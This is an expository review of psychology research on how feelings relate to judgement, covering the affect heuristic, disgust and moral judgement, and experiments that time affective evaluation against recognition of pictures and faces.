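Risk researchers had long been puzzled that people who think a technology is very beneficial also tend to think it is safe. Among real technologies, risk and benefit should, if anything, go together. Suppose that half of new technologies are risky, half are useful, and the two traits are unrelated. If the government bans every technology that is both risky and useless, all the risky ones left on the market are useful, compared with only half of the safe ones. Learning that a legal technology is risky should therefore make us think it more likely to be useful.

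In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and colleagues (2000) proposed that people judge a technology's risks and benefits by consulting their overall feeling about it. On this account, someone who likes nuclear power will judge it useful and safe, while someone who dislikes it will judge it useless and dangerous. They called this shortcut the affect heuristic and compared their model to Zajonc's because it assumes that affect precedes and guides judgements of risk and benefit.

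The researchers reasoned that people in a hurry should rely on the shortcut more. In the first study, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 things, including cars, pesticides and surfing. Half had 5.2 seconds for each rating before the computer started beeping. The correlation between risk and benefit ratings, calculated across students for each item, averaged −.37 under time pressure and −.12 without it. For alcohol, it was −.71 under pressure and .07 without.

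The effect looks weaker when measured within each person. With two extreme items excluded, the average correlation was −.45 for hurried students and −.33 for the others, a difference that was only borderline significant (*p* = .05, one-tailed). The time pressure was also mild. Based on the total times, students took about 4.4 seconds per rating with the clock and 5.5 without it, so even the hurried students had time to read "nuclear power plants" and think of an accident.

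The second study is more important because it tested cause and effect. American students rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about only the risks or only the benefits of each, and rated them again. After students read that nuclear power had a good safety record, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale, and their average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text had not mentioned benefits. Likewise, reading only about benefits generally lowered the perceived risk.

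Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this study with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. These are the average changes in the rating that the text did not address:

| What the text said | Rating it did not address | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
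| Benefit is high | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held. Efendic and colleagues also report correlations of −.87 and −.84 between changes in the two ratings, but these make people look more consistent than they are. Each correlation is based on 12 points, each summarising a whole group's response to one technology. In the original study, the text shifted its target rating in only half of the cases. When it did, the other rating moved as predicted 45 per cent of the time and in the opposite direction 23 per cent.

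The failed prediction is hard to explain with the affect heuristic. People who read that a technology had few benefits rated it as less beneficial. If this made them like it less, they should also have rated it as riskier. Efendic and colleagues suggest that reading about a small benefit may not arouse much feeling, or that people know useless technologies are rarely dangerous, because nobody would accept the danger without a benefit.

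The link between the two judgements is well established, but the claim that affect produces it is still a hypothesis, because neither study showed that feelings caused the changes. People might instead understand "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good", or they might subtract the harm from the benefit before answering. For example, a person who has just read about radioactive waste could sensibly conclude that nuclear power does society less good overall.

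### Risk as feelings

In 2001 the economist George Loewenstein and three colleagues made a broader proposal, which they called "risk as feelings". They argued that fear can arise directly from a situation as well as from a person's estimate of the danger, and that it can control behaviour even when it conflicts with that estimate. For example, someone who knows that flying is safer than driving may still drive out of fear. Most theories of risky choice assumed that people estimate how likely and how bad each outcome is and then choose, with fear as either a by-product or one more outcome to consider.

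They explained the conflict by arguing that feelings and estimates respond to different things. Fear depends on how vivid and how close a danger is, and only weakly on its probability. In an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, people typically said they would pay $7 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of an electric shock and $10 to avoid a 99 per cent chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, they would pay $1 and $18. The thought of a shock seems unpleasant whether or not the shock is likely.

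*Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* (Slovic, Peters and colleagues, 2005) similarly contrasts fast, instinctive reactions to danger with logic and scientific deliberation. Both accounts resemble Zajonc's in treating feeling as partly independent of considered belief. However, a person must understand what a shock is to fear an imagined one, and Lazarus would have called that understanding an appraisal.

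### Moral judgement before moral reasoning

Until the 1990s, most psychologists who studied morality followed Lawrence Kohlberg, who thought that moral judgement comes mainly from reasoning. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) argued that the judgement comes first. In his social intuitionist model, a person hears about an act, immediately senses that it is wrong, judges it wrong, and only then looks for reasons, which serve mainly to persuade other people. The model is social because what other people say can give a person new intuitions. Haidt thought this happened far more often than people changing their minds by private reflection. He has said that the article drew on the ideas of Hume and Zajonc about the primacy of affect.

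One piece of evidence was "moral dumbfounding". Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy told students a story about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, using two kinds of contraception, and feel closer afterwards. Most students said this was wrong. When they mentioned birth defects or emotional damage, the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out. Many eventually admitted they had no reason but still insisted it was wrong.

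Later researchers argued that these people did have reasons, which the interviewer had refused to accept. Edward Royzman and colleagues found in 2015 that people tended not to believe the sex was harmless. Once the researchers took such doubts into account, hardly anyone counted as dumbfounded. In 2019 Matthew Stanley and colleagues found that people condemned harmless taboo violations more severely when they thought harm had been likely. Drawing attention to what could have gone wrong also made their judgements harsher. The risk of harm is a good reason to condemn an act, since most of us condemn a drunk driver who happens to get home safely.

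Haidt could reply that people invent the worry about harm to justify their disgust. Cillian McHugh and colleagues gave this reply some support when they found that people who cited possible harm did not apply the principle consistently to other activities. But if pointing out possible harm changes people's judgements, some of their reasons must affect the judgement, not just justify it afterwards.

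Studies that compare disgust with beliefs about harm also count against Haidt's view. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, describe two by Royzman and colleagues. In one, people considered dilemmas in which someone had to commit incest to prevent serious harm. Their beliefs about which option would do the least harm predicted their judgements better than the relative strength of their disgust and sympathy did. In the other, people judged a guest who spits into a napkin at a dinner party. Whether they thought anyone "was negatively affected" predicted their judgements better than how disgusting they found the act.

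### Disgust from a dirty desk

If disgust causes moral condemnation, disgust from an unrelated source might make people condemn an act more harshly. Thalia Wheatley and Haidt tested this in 2005 by hypnotising people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a particular word, either "take" or "often". People judged acts to be more immoral when the description contained their word. In 2008 Simone Schnall, Haidt and colleagues found that a foul-smelling spray also made moral judgements harsher. A filthy desk, a disgusting memory and a disgusting film clip did so only in people who pay close attention to their bodily sensations.

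Landy and Goodwin combined 50 such experiments, including unpublished ones:

| Experiments | Average effect of disgust (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| All 50 | 0.11 |
| Published only | 0.17 |
| Unpublished only | 0.03 |
| Published, corrected for missing studies | −0.01 |

An effect of 0.11 amounts to about one and a half points on the 100-point scale that some of these studies use. The corrected figure is uncertain because the method estimates missing results from the lopsided pattern of the published ones, and small studies can find larger effects for reasons other than missing results, such as using stronger smells. Even without the correction, disgust has very little effect.

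Smells and tastes had the largest effects in the meta-analysis, so a disgusting drink should be a favourable test of the theory. In 2011 Kendall Eskine and colleagues gave 57 people a bitter herbal tonic, fruit punch or water, and then asked them to judge acts such as shoplifting and eating one's dead dog. The tonic made judgements harsher by more than a standard deviation. Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, repeated the experiment with 1,137 people in 11 studies. The average severity was 70.65 out of 100 after the bitter drink, 68.94 after water and 71.29 after the sweet drink. People rated the tonic 5.84 out of 7 for disgust, compared with 1.36 for water, so a weak drink can't explain the result. Since the sweet drink produced the harshest judgements, the small difference between tonic and water is poor evidence for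 an effect of disgust.

Allowing for the limits that earlier studies had found doesn't restore the effect either. In two experiments with 1,412 people in total, *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments* found no direct effect of disgust, and sensitivity to bodily states made no difference. When other researchers do find an effect, it may not be specific to disgust. Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, had people put a hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water while they judged various offences. Those with a hand in ice water judged most severely. In a second experiment, however, imitation vomit led people to recommend harsher punishment for violations of purity than for other offences.

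### Intuition without emotion

These failures weaken Haidt's model less than they weaken the claim that disgust drives moral judgement, because his term, "moral intuitions (including moral emotions)", allows for intuitions that are not emotions. A fluent speaker of English hears at once that "she have left" is wrong, usually without being able to state the rule and without feeling upset. People might detect unfairness in much the same way. Haidt later played down the contrast between emotion and cognition and wrote that the important contrast is between intuition and reasoning, both kinds of cognition.

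This is a good defence of the claim that moral judgement often comes before deliberate reasoning, but it removes most of the ideas in the model that came from Zajonc. If an intuition is a rapid, unconscious assessment of who did what to whom, it is very close to the fast appraisal that Lazarus and Arnold described.

Emotion Researcher's *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment* distinguishes the strong view that emotion determines what counts as a moral matter from weaker views on which it only intensifies disapproval or nudges an opinion. Experiments with dirty desks and bitter drinks mostly test whether emotion nudges an opinion. Their failure makes the strong view harder to believe, but someone could still hold that disgust at the act being judged matters, even if disgust at a dirty desk doesn't.

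### Feelings about the object and feelings from elsewhere

Psychologists call a feeling integral if it comes from the thing being judged, such as dread of nuclear power, and incidental if it comes from something else, such as a mood caused by the weather. Schwarz and Clore explain why some incidental feelings should influence unrelated judgements more easily than others. We are "in" a bad mood but angry "about" something in particular, so we are less likely to mistake anger for a reaction to something else.

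Most of the research on everyday judgement provides poor evidence that incidental feelings influence it. The weather has little or no effect on reported life satisfaction, and unrelated disgust hardly changes moral judgements. Incidental feelings seem to have more influence when people judge something they know almost nothing about, such as a Chinese character in a priming task or a new deck in the Iowa Gambling Task. People who already have views on a subject, such as bribery, have less need to rely on a passing feeling.

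Integral feelings have a much more consistent connection with judgement. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined data on 72,443 people and found a correlation of .23 between how easily people are disgusted and how severely they judge moral matters. This doesn't establish that disgust causes severe judgement, and it concerns a general tendency rather than disgust at a particular act. As Landy and Goodwin point out, conservative politics could contribute to both. Strict people might also feel disgusted more often because they notice other people's bad hygiene more.

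Proving that an integral feeling *causes* a judgement is much harder, because anything that changes how people feel about nuclear power usually also changes what they believe about it. Researchers therefore turned to foul smells, which should arouse disgust without giving people any information about the act they are judging. Integral feelings are more strongly associated with judgement, but the experiments best able to isolate a causal effect used incidental feelings and mostly found very little.

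### Are such judgements rational?

A feeling about a technology can sum up years of experience, much as Damasio thought somatic markers do, and consulting it is quicker than listing pros and cons. Feelings can also express values that a death toll leaves out. Two industries might kill the same number of people each year, but one kills workers who accepted the danger for good pay and the other kills children who live nearby. Someone can dread the second industry more without being mistaken about the number of deaths. If people do discount a mood once they know its cause, as Schwarz and Clore found, they are treating it as they should treat any irrelevant evidence.

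However, the affect heuristic also leads people to conclusions that don't follow. Running without imported oil doesn't make a power station less likely to leak, but an advertiser could make a product seem safer by praising its benefits. People who would pay almost as much to avoid a 1 per cent chance of a shock as a 99 per cent chance will also spend money badly, unless they are mostly paying for relief from worry. The risk ratings are harder to call irrational, because people may have understood "beneficial" to mean beneficial on balance.

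The same disagreement exists about disgust. In 1997 the bioethicist Leon Kass argued against human cloning partly by claiming that repugnance can express wisdom we can't fully put into words. Martha Nussbaum replied in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004) that people have felt the same repugnance towards Jews, women and homosexuals, and that disgust is therefore an unreliable basis for law. Kass acknowledged that people now calmly accept some things that once disgusted them, but he gave no reliable way to tell wise repugnance from prejudice.

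If a bitter drink barely changes how people judge a thief, and if sunshine changes life satisfaction as little as the Chinese study reported in 2025 suggests, feelings with unrelated causes are probably not a major source of error in judgements like these. But a feeling caused by the person being judged can also be irrelevant. A defendant's skin disease, for example, may cause disgust but has no bearing on guilt. Recent work such as *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral* has turned from unrelated smells to disgust at the person.

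## Timing feeling against recognition directly, from 2006

People who judge nuclear power or shoplifting already know what they are judging. To find out whether affect comes before recognition, researchers have to time the two against each other. Franikowski (2023), in *Semantic or Affective Primacy?*, found hardly any attempts to do this between 1909, the year of Nakashima's experiments, and 2010.

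### What a fair comparison needs

Many experiments have measured how fast people evaluate things, and many others how fast people categorise them. Lai, Hagoort and Casasanto (2012), in *Affective Primacy vs. Cognitive Primacy*, point out that speeds from the two kinds of experiment can't be compared, because the stimuli differ. If people call a snarling dog unpleasant faster than they call a distant heron a bird, this may be because the dog fills the picture. In a fair test, people would make both judgements about the same pictures.

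Even then, the choice of pictures can decide the outcome. In a photograph taken from far away, it is easier to tell a man from a woman than a happy person from a sad one, while in a close-up the reverse may be true. The two judgements therefore have to be equally difficult. Zajonc found that Nakashima's experiment did not meet this condition, and no later experiment has fully met it.

Response times are also limited because they show when a person finished judging, not when the relevant information first reached the brain. Suppose a picture of a snake starts to register as bad after 80 milliseconds and as an animal after 100. If the person needs another 400 milliseconds to be sure that it is bad, but only 250 to be sure that it is an animal, they can answer "animal" at 350 milliseconds and "bad" at 480. Recognition will seem to come first by 130 milliseconds, although the affective information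 started to register 20 milliseconds earlier.

### The argument from the visual cortex

Storbeck, Robinson and McCourt (2006), in *Semantic Processing Precedes Affect Retrieval*, argued from brain research that recognition has to come before feeling. Their case centres on the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. In monkeys, some cells there fire for faces and others for geometric shapes, within about 50 milliseconds. The area also fires in the same pattern for an object whatever its size, angle or lighting. Their example is the Sears Tower in Chicago, which looks quite different from the street and from an aeroplane.

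According to Storbeck and colleagues, cells in this area fire in the same way whether an object is good or bad. They concluded that the area first identifies the object, and that the amygdala and parts of the frontal cortex then use the result to retrieve its value. (The gratings experiment that Duncan and Barrett cited suggests that an earlier part of the visual cortex can respond to learned value, so the division of labour may not be so neat.)

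The best evidence for this dependence comes from experiments that disabled the area. In 1987 Fukuda and colleagues did this temporarily in monkeys by cooling it. The monkeys became bad at choosing rewarding objects, such as bananas, over worthless ones, such as baseballs. Storbeck and Clore add that the monkeys could still tell food from non-food by taste, so they had not lost the ability to value things. In a later study, amygdala cells that normally responded to the sight of significant objects stopped responding while the visual cortex was disabled.

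A human patient, L.F., is a parallel case. He had lost the connections between the inferior temporal cortex and the amygdala, could not recognise faces, and was no longer aroused by pictures of nude women, though erotic stories read aloud still aroused him. If a subcortical route could evaluate such pictures, it should still have been available to him. L.F. did show the mere exposure effect, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on the amygdala, though Zajonc had come to believe it might.

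This is good evidence that primates need the visual cortex to evaluate complex objects by sight, but it doesn't settle whether they need it for simpler stimuli. Storbeck and colleagues accept that rats can learn to fear a light after losing the visual cortex, but point out that the rats only have to notice whether the light is on. People in psychology experiments usually have to distinguish one face or word from another.

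Storbeck and Clore's definition of identification is also undemanding. It requires only that the visual cortex has produced its distinctive pattern for the object. Zajonc might have accepted identification in this sense, since he granted that people must have discriminated between the octagons at some level.

### The case against automatic evaluation

In their 2007 review, Storbeck and Clore extended the argument to all three of the claims they wanted to reject. They argued against independence by citing the cooling experiments and the dense two-way connections between the brain areas involved in emotion and cognition. To argue against automaticity, they cited an experiment in which emotional words distracted people from another task only when that task was easy. If people evaluated words automatically, the words should have distracted them from a harder task too. They also cited recordings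 in which brain potentials always reflected what kind of thing people were seeing, but reflected its value only when people had to evaluate it or when the emotional content was strong.

Storbeck and Clore described an experiment that counts against affective priority. Nine people categorised or evaluated single words over five days, with more than 500 trials a day. They had to answer within a set time, ranging from 100 milliseconds to two seconds. When the time was very short, they were more accurate about category than about value. This design has an advantage over measuring ordinary response times, because it shows how much people know at each moment rather than when they feel ready to answer. But the stimuli were words, which people have to read before they have any reason to like or dislike them.

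The second half of the review describes influences in the other direction. For instance, people who listened to sad music at the foot of a hill judged it steeper than did people who listened to happy music, although both groups tilted a board by hand to a similar angle to match its slope. Such results support the view that affect and cognition interact, but have no bearing on which comes first.

### How quickly people detect an animal

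Recognition is much faster than in older models of affect, whether or not it comes before feeling. In 1996 Simon Thorpe and colleagues flashed photographs of natural scenes for 20 milliseconds and asked people to respond if they saw an animal. Brain potentials for scenes with and without animals began to differ after about 150 milliseconds. Ten years later, Kirchner and Thorpe showed two scenes side by side, and people began moving their eyes towards the one with an animal in as little as 120 milliseconds.

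Lähteenmäki and colleagues contrast the 150-millisecond figure for categorisation with the earliest consistent effects of emotional content on brain potentials, which they put at about 170 milliseconds for faces and 200 to 300 for complex scenes. This suggests that categorisation comes first, but the figures come from different experiments with different pictures. Scalp electrodes may also miss early activity deep in the brain, such as the amygdala response to fearful faces after 74 milliseconds.

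Some researchers have proposed even earlier times for categorisation. In 2001 Rufin VanRullen and Thorpe found that brain potentials differed between categories of picture after only 70 to 80 milliseconds. This early difference had little relation to the answers people gave, but a later difference, at about 190 milliseconds, was related to them. Storbeck and colleagues took the early signal as a sign of unconscious categorisation. But photographs of animals tend to differ from other photographs in shape, colour and texture, and the brain could have registered those differences before it categorised anything.

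### Judging the same scenes both ways

Nummenmaa, Hyönä and Calvo (2010) made the most direct comparison in *Semantic categorization precedes affective evaluation of visual scenes*. They briefly showed people two scenes at once, one emotional and one neutral, away from where the people were looking. In one task, people had to look at the pleasant or unpleasant scene. In the other, they had to look at the scene with an animal in it. Eye movements suit this test because people can make them sooner than they can press a key.

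People could do both tasks reliably in less than 220 milliseconds, but they were always faster at finding the animal. The result was the same when they looked straight at a single scene and pressed a key. Lai and colleagues count categorisation as coming first in all six experiments. People also needed a shorter exposure to categorise a scene accurately than to evaluate it. Nummenmaa and colleagues concluded that people can't evaluate a scene without first recognising what is in it.

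Recognition consistently came before evaluation, but this does not show that evaluation depends on recognition. Evaluation may also have been the harder task, since animals tend to have eyes, legs and fur, while pleasant scenes may have no visible feature in common. Nummenmaa and colleagues partly dealt with this by asking about broad, ordinary and narrow categories. People answered all of these questions faster than they evaluated the scene.

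Vision away from the centre of gaze is blurry, so it should favour affect if affect needs only coarse information. Calvo, Avero and Nummenmaa (2011), in *Primacy of emotional vs. semantic scene recognition in peripheral vision*, tested this by showing scenes for 150 milliseconds, either at the centre of gaze or 5.2 degrees to the side (about three finger-widths at arm's length). When the scenes were to the side, people were slower and less accurate at judging pleasantness than at telling animals from humans. Judging pleasantness also had no advantage over telling women from men. Moving the scenes to the side harmed affective judgements at least as much as the others, which is the opposite of what we would expect if affect relied on a fast, crude system.

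Lähteenmäki and colleagues came closer to matching the difficulty of the two tasks. In their experiment with masked pictures of animals and food, people were about equally accurate at telling animals from objects and pleasant pictures from unpleasant ones, but they were slower to judge pleasantness, taking 833 milliseconds on average compared with 762 to categorise a picture. The gap was about 95 milliseconds when pictures were shown for 40 or 80 milliseconds, but there was no reliable gap when they were shown for 10.

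Pictures that people took longer to categorise also tended to take longer to evaluate, with a correlation of .31, but only when people had at least partly seen them. Lähteenmäki and colleagues took this as a sign that evaluation depends on recognition. However, a picture that is hard to make out would slow both judgements even if neither depended on the other.

### When the order reverses

Lai and colleagues suspected that neither judgement is always faster, and that the order depends on what people have been thinking about. They showed 32 Dutch students photographs of scenes for 300 milliseconds each. For half the session the students judged whether the scenes were pleasant or unpleasant, and for the other half whether they were indoors or outdoors. Words such as "bunny", "cockroach", "princess" and "murderer" appeared at random between the scenes. Half the students judged whether each word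 was positive or negative, which gave them an affective context. The other half judged whether it named an animal or a human.

In the affective context, students judged pleasantness 132 milliseconds faster than they judged indoors or outdoors. In the other context they were only 36 milliseconds faster. A second experiment, with 32 other students, swapped the roles, so that the words were the items of interest and the scenes provided the context. These are the average response times implied by the simpler of Lai and colleagues' two statistical models, in milliseconds:

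| Judgement | Affective context | Non-affective context |
|---|---|---|
| Scene: pleasant or unpleasant | 891 | 877 |
| Scene: indoors or outdoors | 1,024 | 912 |
| Word: positive or negative | 822 | 917 |
| Word: animal or human | 869 | 844 |

With words, the order reversed. Students evaluated them faster than they categorised them in the affective context, and more slowly in the other.

The simpler model allows for some students being slower overall and some pictures being harder overall. The stricter model also allows the gap between the two judgements to vary by student and picture, so a few unusual cases are less likely to be mistaken for a general effect. The influence of context on scenes was clear in the simpler model (*t* = −4.42) but not significant in the stricter one (*t* = −1.67, where the threshold is about 2 in either direction). The influence of context on words was significant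 in both. But in the stricter model, only the advantage of categorising words in the non-affective context was reliable, so the other half of the reversal is uncertain.

The table also shows that the affective context did not make students evaluate scenes faster. Most of the difference arose because they were slow to judge whether a scene was indoors or outdoors, perhaps because they found it hard to switch from thinking about good and bad. This is clearer evidence that response times depend heavily on the task than that context changes the speed of affect.

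Averaged over both contexts, students evaluated scenes faster than they categorised them, and this held in the stricter model. Lai and colleagues present this as a refutation of Nummenmaa and colleagues' conclusion. It refutes the idea that every judgement of category is faster than every judgement of value. But people can find the sight of a wounded soldier unpleasant without knowing whether the soldier is indoors. The cognitive primacy hypothesis requires only that they first recognise the soldier or the wound, and Lai and colleagues did not time that recognition.

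### Timing the feeling itself

In all these experiments, people judged whether a picture was pleasant, which they could have done without feeling anything. Franikowski therefore asked people when the feeling began. Franikowski's eight experiments used pictures of subjects such as cats, children, spiders and mouldy food. In some, people reported where a rotating spot was when they recognised the object or began to feel something. In others, they judged the order of events or whether they were simultaneous, or pressed a key as soon as they recognised the object or felt something.

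Recognition came first with every method. In the experiments that relied on judgements of time, the feeling came an average of 117 milliseconds after recognition, for both pleasant and unpleasant pictures. People who were slower to recognise the objects were also slower to feel something (*r* = .50). When people also judged pleasantness, their judgements came after recognition but before the feeling. Earlier experiments that used judgements of pleasantness may therefore have made affect look faster than it was.

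Franikowski also tried to test whether feeling depends on recognition by delaying recognition. Moderately blurred pictures took longer to recognise, and the feelings they aroused came later too. In a statistical analysis, the delay in recognition accounted for part of the delay in feeling. This is better evidence of dependence than a difference in speed alone, but blurring also affects any simple shape or texture that might arouse feeling directly, so it could delay both processes separately.

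Giving the pictures false colours delayed the feeling without delaying recognition. Franikowski attributes the delay to weaker feelings, which take longer to notice. The result shows that recognition alone doesn't determine when a feeling arises, though recognition may still be necessary. Zajonc might have found this somewhat encouraging, since colour was his main example of a feature that arouses affect.

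A small minority of participants showed a different pattern. For the rest, these experiments are good evidence against Wundt's claim that feelings enter awareness before ideas. The results conflict with the timeline study by Tsikandilakis and colleagues, in which most people said the bodily experience came at once, but the experiments used far better methods than that study. Zajonc's hypothesis also allows for affect that a person does not yet feel, which these experiments can't detect.

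### Scrambled scenes

Researchers can look for such affect in the brain's electrical activity. Emotional pictures produce a larger late positive potential than neutral pictures do. This slow brain wave is usually clear by about 400 milliseconds after a picture appears. *Time will tell* (Codispoti, Micucci and De Cesarei, 2021) examined whether the difference persists when people can't tell what they are looking at.

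The researchers converted photographs to black and white and scrambled them by shifting the positions of the light and dark bands that make up an image. This preserves overall brightness and contrast but gradually turns the scene into a cloudy texture. In each experiment, 20 participants said whether each picture showed a person or an animal. The pictures of people included erotic couples, mutilated bodies and neutral scenes.

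| Experiment | Scrambling | Correct answers | Larger brain response to emotional pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 49% | None |
| 1 | 65% | 58% | None |
| 1 | 55% | 82% | Pleasant only, after 800 ms |
| 1 | None | 99% | Both kinds, from 400 ms |
| 2 | 58% | 76% | None |
| 2 | 55% | 86% | Pleasant from 400 ms, unpleasant from 800 ms |
| 2 | 50% | 96% | Pleasant from 400 ms, unpleasant from 800 ms |
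| 2 | None | 100% | Both kinds, from 400 ms |

The emotional effect appeared only when people categorised the pictures fairly accurately, but they could often categorise pictures that produced no emotional effect. Codispoti and colleagues concluded that people must understand the scene to have this kind of emotional response. Brightness and contrast did not cause the effect, since scrambling the pictures left both unchanged.

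These results are less informative about quick, crude affect. A response that begins after 400 milliseconds is too late to be the brain's first reaction, and scrambling destroys the shapes that a simple threat detector would need. All the emotional pictures showed people, so participants could know that a picture contained a person without knowing whether that person was embracing someone or dead. Codispoti and colleagues also advise caution because people had more than a second to decide, and because knowing that the answer could only be "person" or "animal" made the task easier.

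The late positive potential may not reflect valence, because it is larger for both pleasant and unpleasant pictures than for neutral ones. *Dissociating Affective Salience and Valence in (Very) Long‐Latency ERPs* tested in 224 people whether responses to pleasant and unpleasant pictures differ in a later period.

### Decoding valence and category from the same brain activity

Newer methods don't rely on button presses or late brain waves. Researchers, including Coutinho and colleagues, train a program on EEG recordings and find the earliest moment at which it can distinguish two kinds of picture. Wei, Robinson and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Parallel processing of distinct facial signals* and found that the program could distinguish pictures by valence earlier than by a semantic category.

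They showed 40 people 900 faces, 12 times each, for 133 milliseconds at a time. The viewers only had to watch a dot and press a key when it turned red, so they had no reason to evaluate or categorise the faces. Other people had already rated how positive each expression was and how masculine each face looked. They then tested whether the program could separate the 200 most positive faces from the 200 most negative, and the 200 most masculine from the 200 most feminine.

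| | First above chance (95% interval) | Peak (95% interval) | Accuracy at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative expression | 82 ms (70 to 86) | 94 ms (90 to 133) | 51.5% |
| Masculine or feminine face | 94 ms (82 to 133) | 145 ms (145 to 266) | 51.7% |

Accuracy was barely above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but it was consistent across people. The program was also tested on faces it had not been trained on. Valence was briefly easier to decode than sex at around 100 milliseconds, but sex was easier from about 164 milliseconds.

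This is the strongest recent result in favour of affect, and it meets the requirement that both measurements use the same set of faces. But the two starting times are only 12 milliseconds apart and their intervals overlap. Wei and colleagues did not match the two distinctions for difficulty. They checked the pictures' brightness and argue that it can't explain the timing difference because it varied with both valence and sex. But the brightness gap was nearly twice as large for valence (*t* = 3.91 against 2.22, with the same number of pictures), which could have made valence detectable slightly earlier.

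It is also doubtful that the program detected affect. The raters judged the expression on the face, not how it made them feel, and nobody measured whether the viewers reacted to it. As with the amygdala's early response to fearful faces, the signal may reflect only the shape of the features. The sex of a face is not a good stand-in for recognition either, because people can recognise that something is a face, or even that it is smiling, before they work out whether it belongs to a man or a woman.

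Early decoding does not show that the brain has recognised anything. In *Investigating the temporal dynamics and modeling of mid-level feature representations in humans*, a program could use viewers' brain signals to distinguish individual scenes as early as 60 milliseconds after they appeared. At that point, those signals may reflect little more than the arrangement of light and dark. Even if a program can separate pictures of snakes from pictures of rabbits that early, the viewer's brain may not yet have identified either animal.

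The opposite error is also possible, because a signal may exist for some time before a program can detect it. Weak signals and signals from deep in the brain will seem to start late. The program also has a less consistent pattern to find when the category varies in appearance, as Wei and colleagues' own data illustrate. In a second analysis, they compared brain activity with the ratings of all the faces, including paintings, toys and objects that happen to look like faces. They could detect valence at about 90 milliseconds, but could not reliably detect sex. When they left out the roughly 60 images that were not human faces, sex became detectable at 86 milliseconds.
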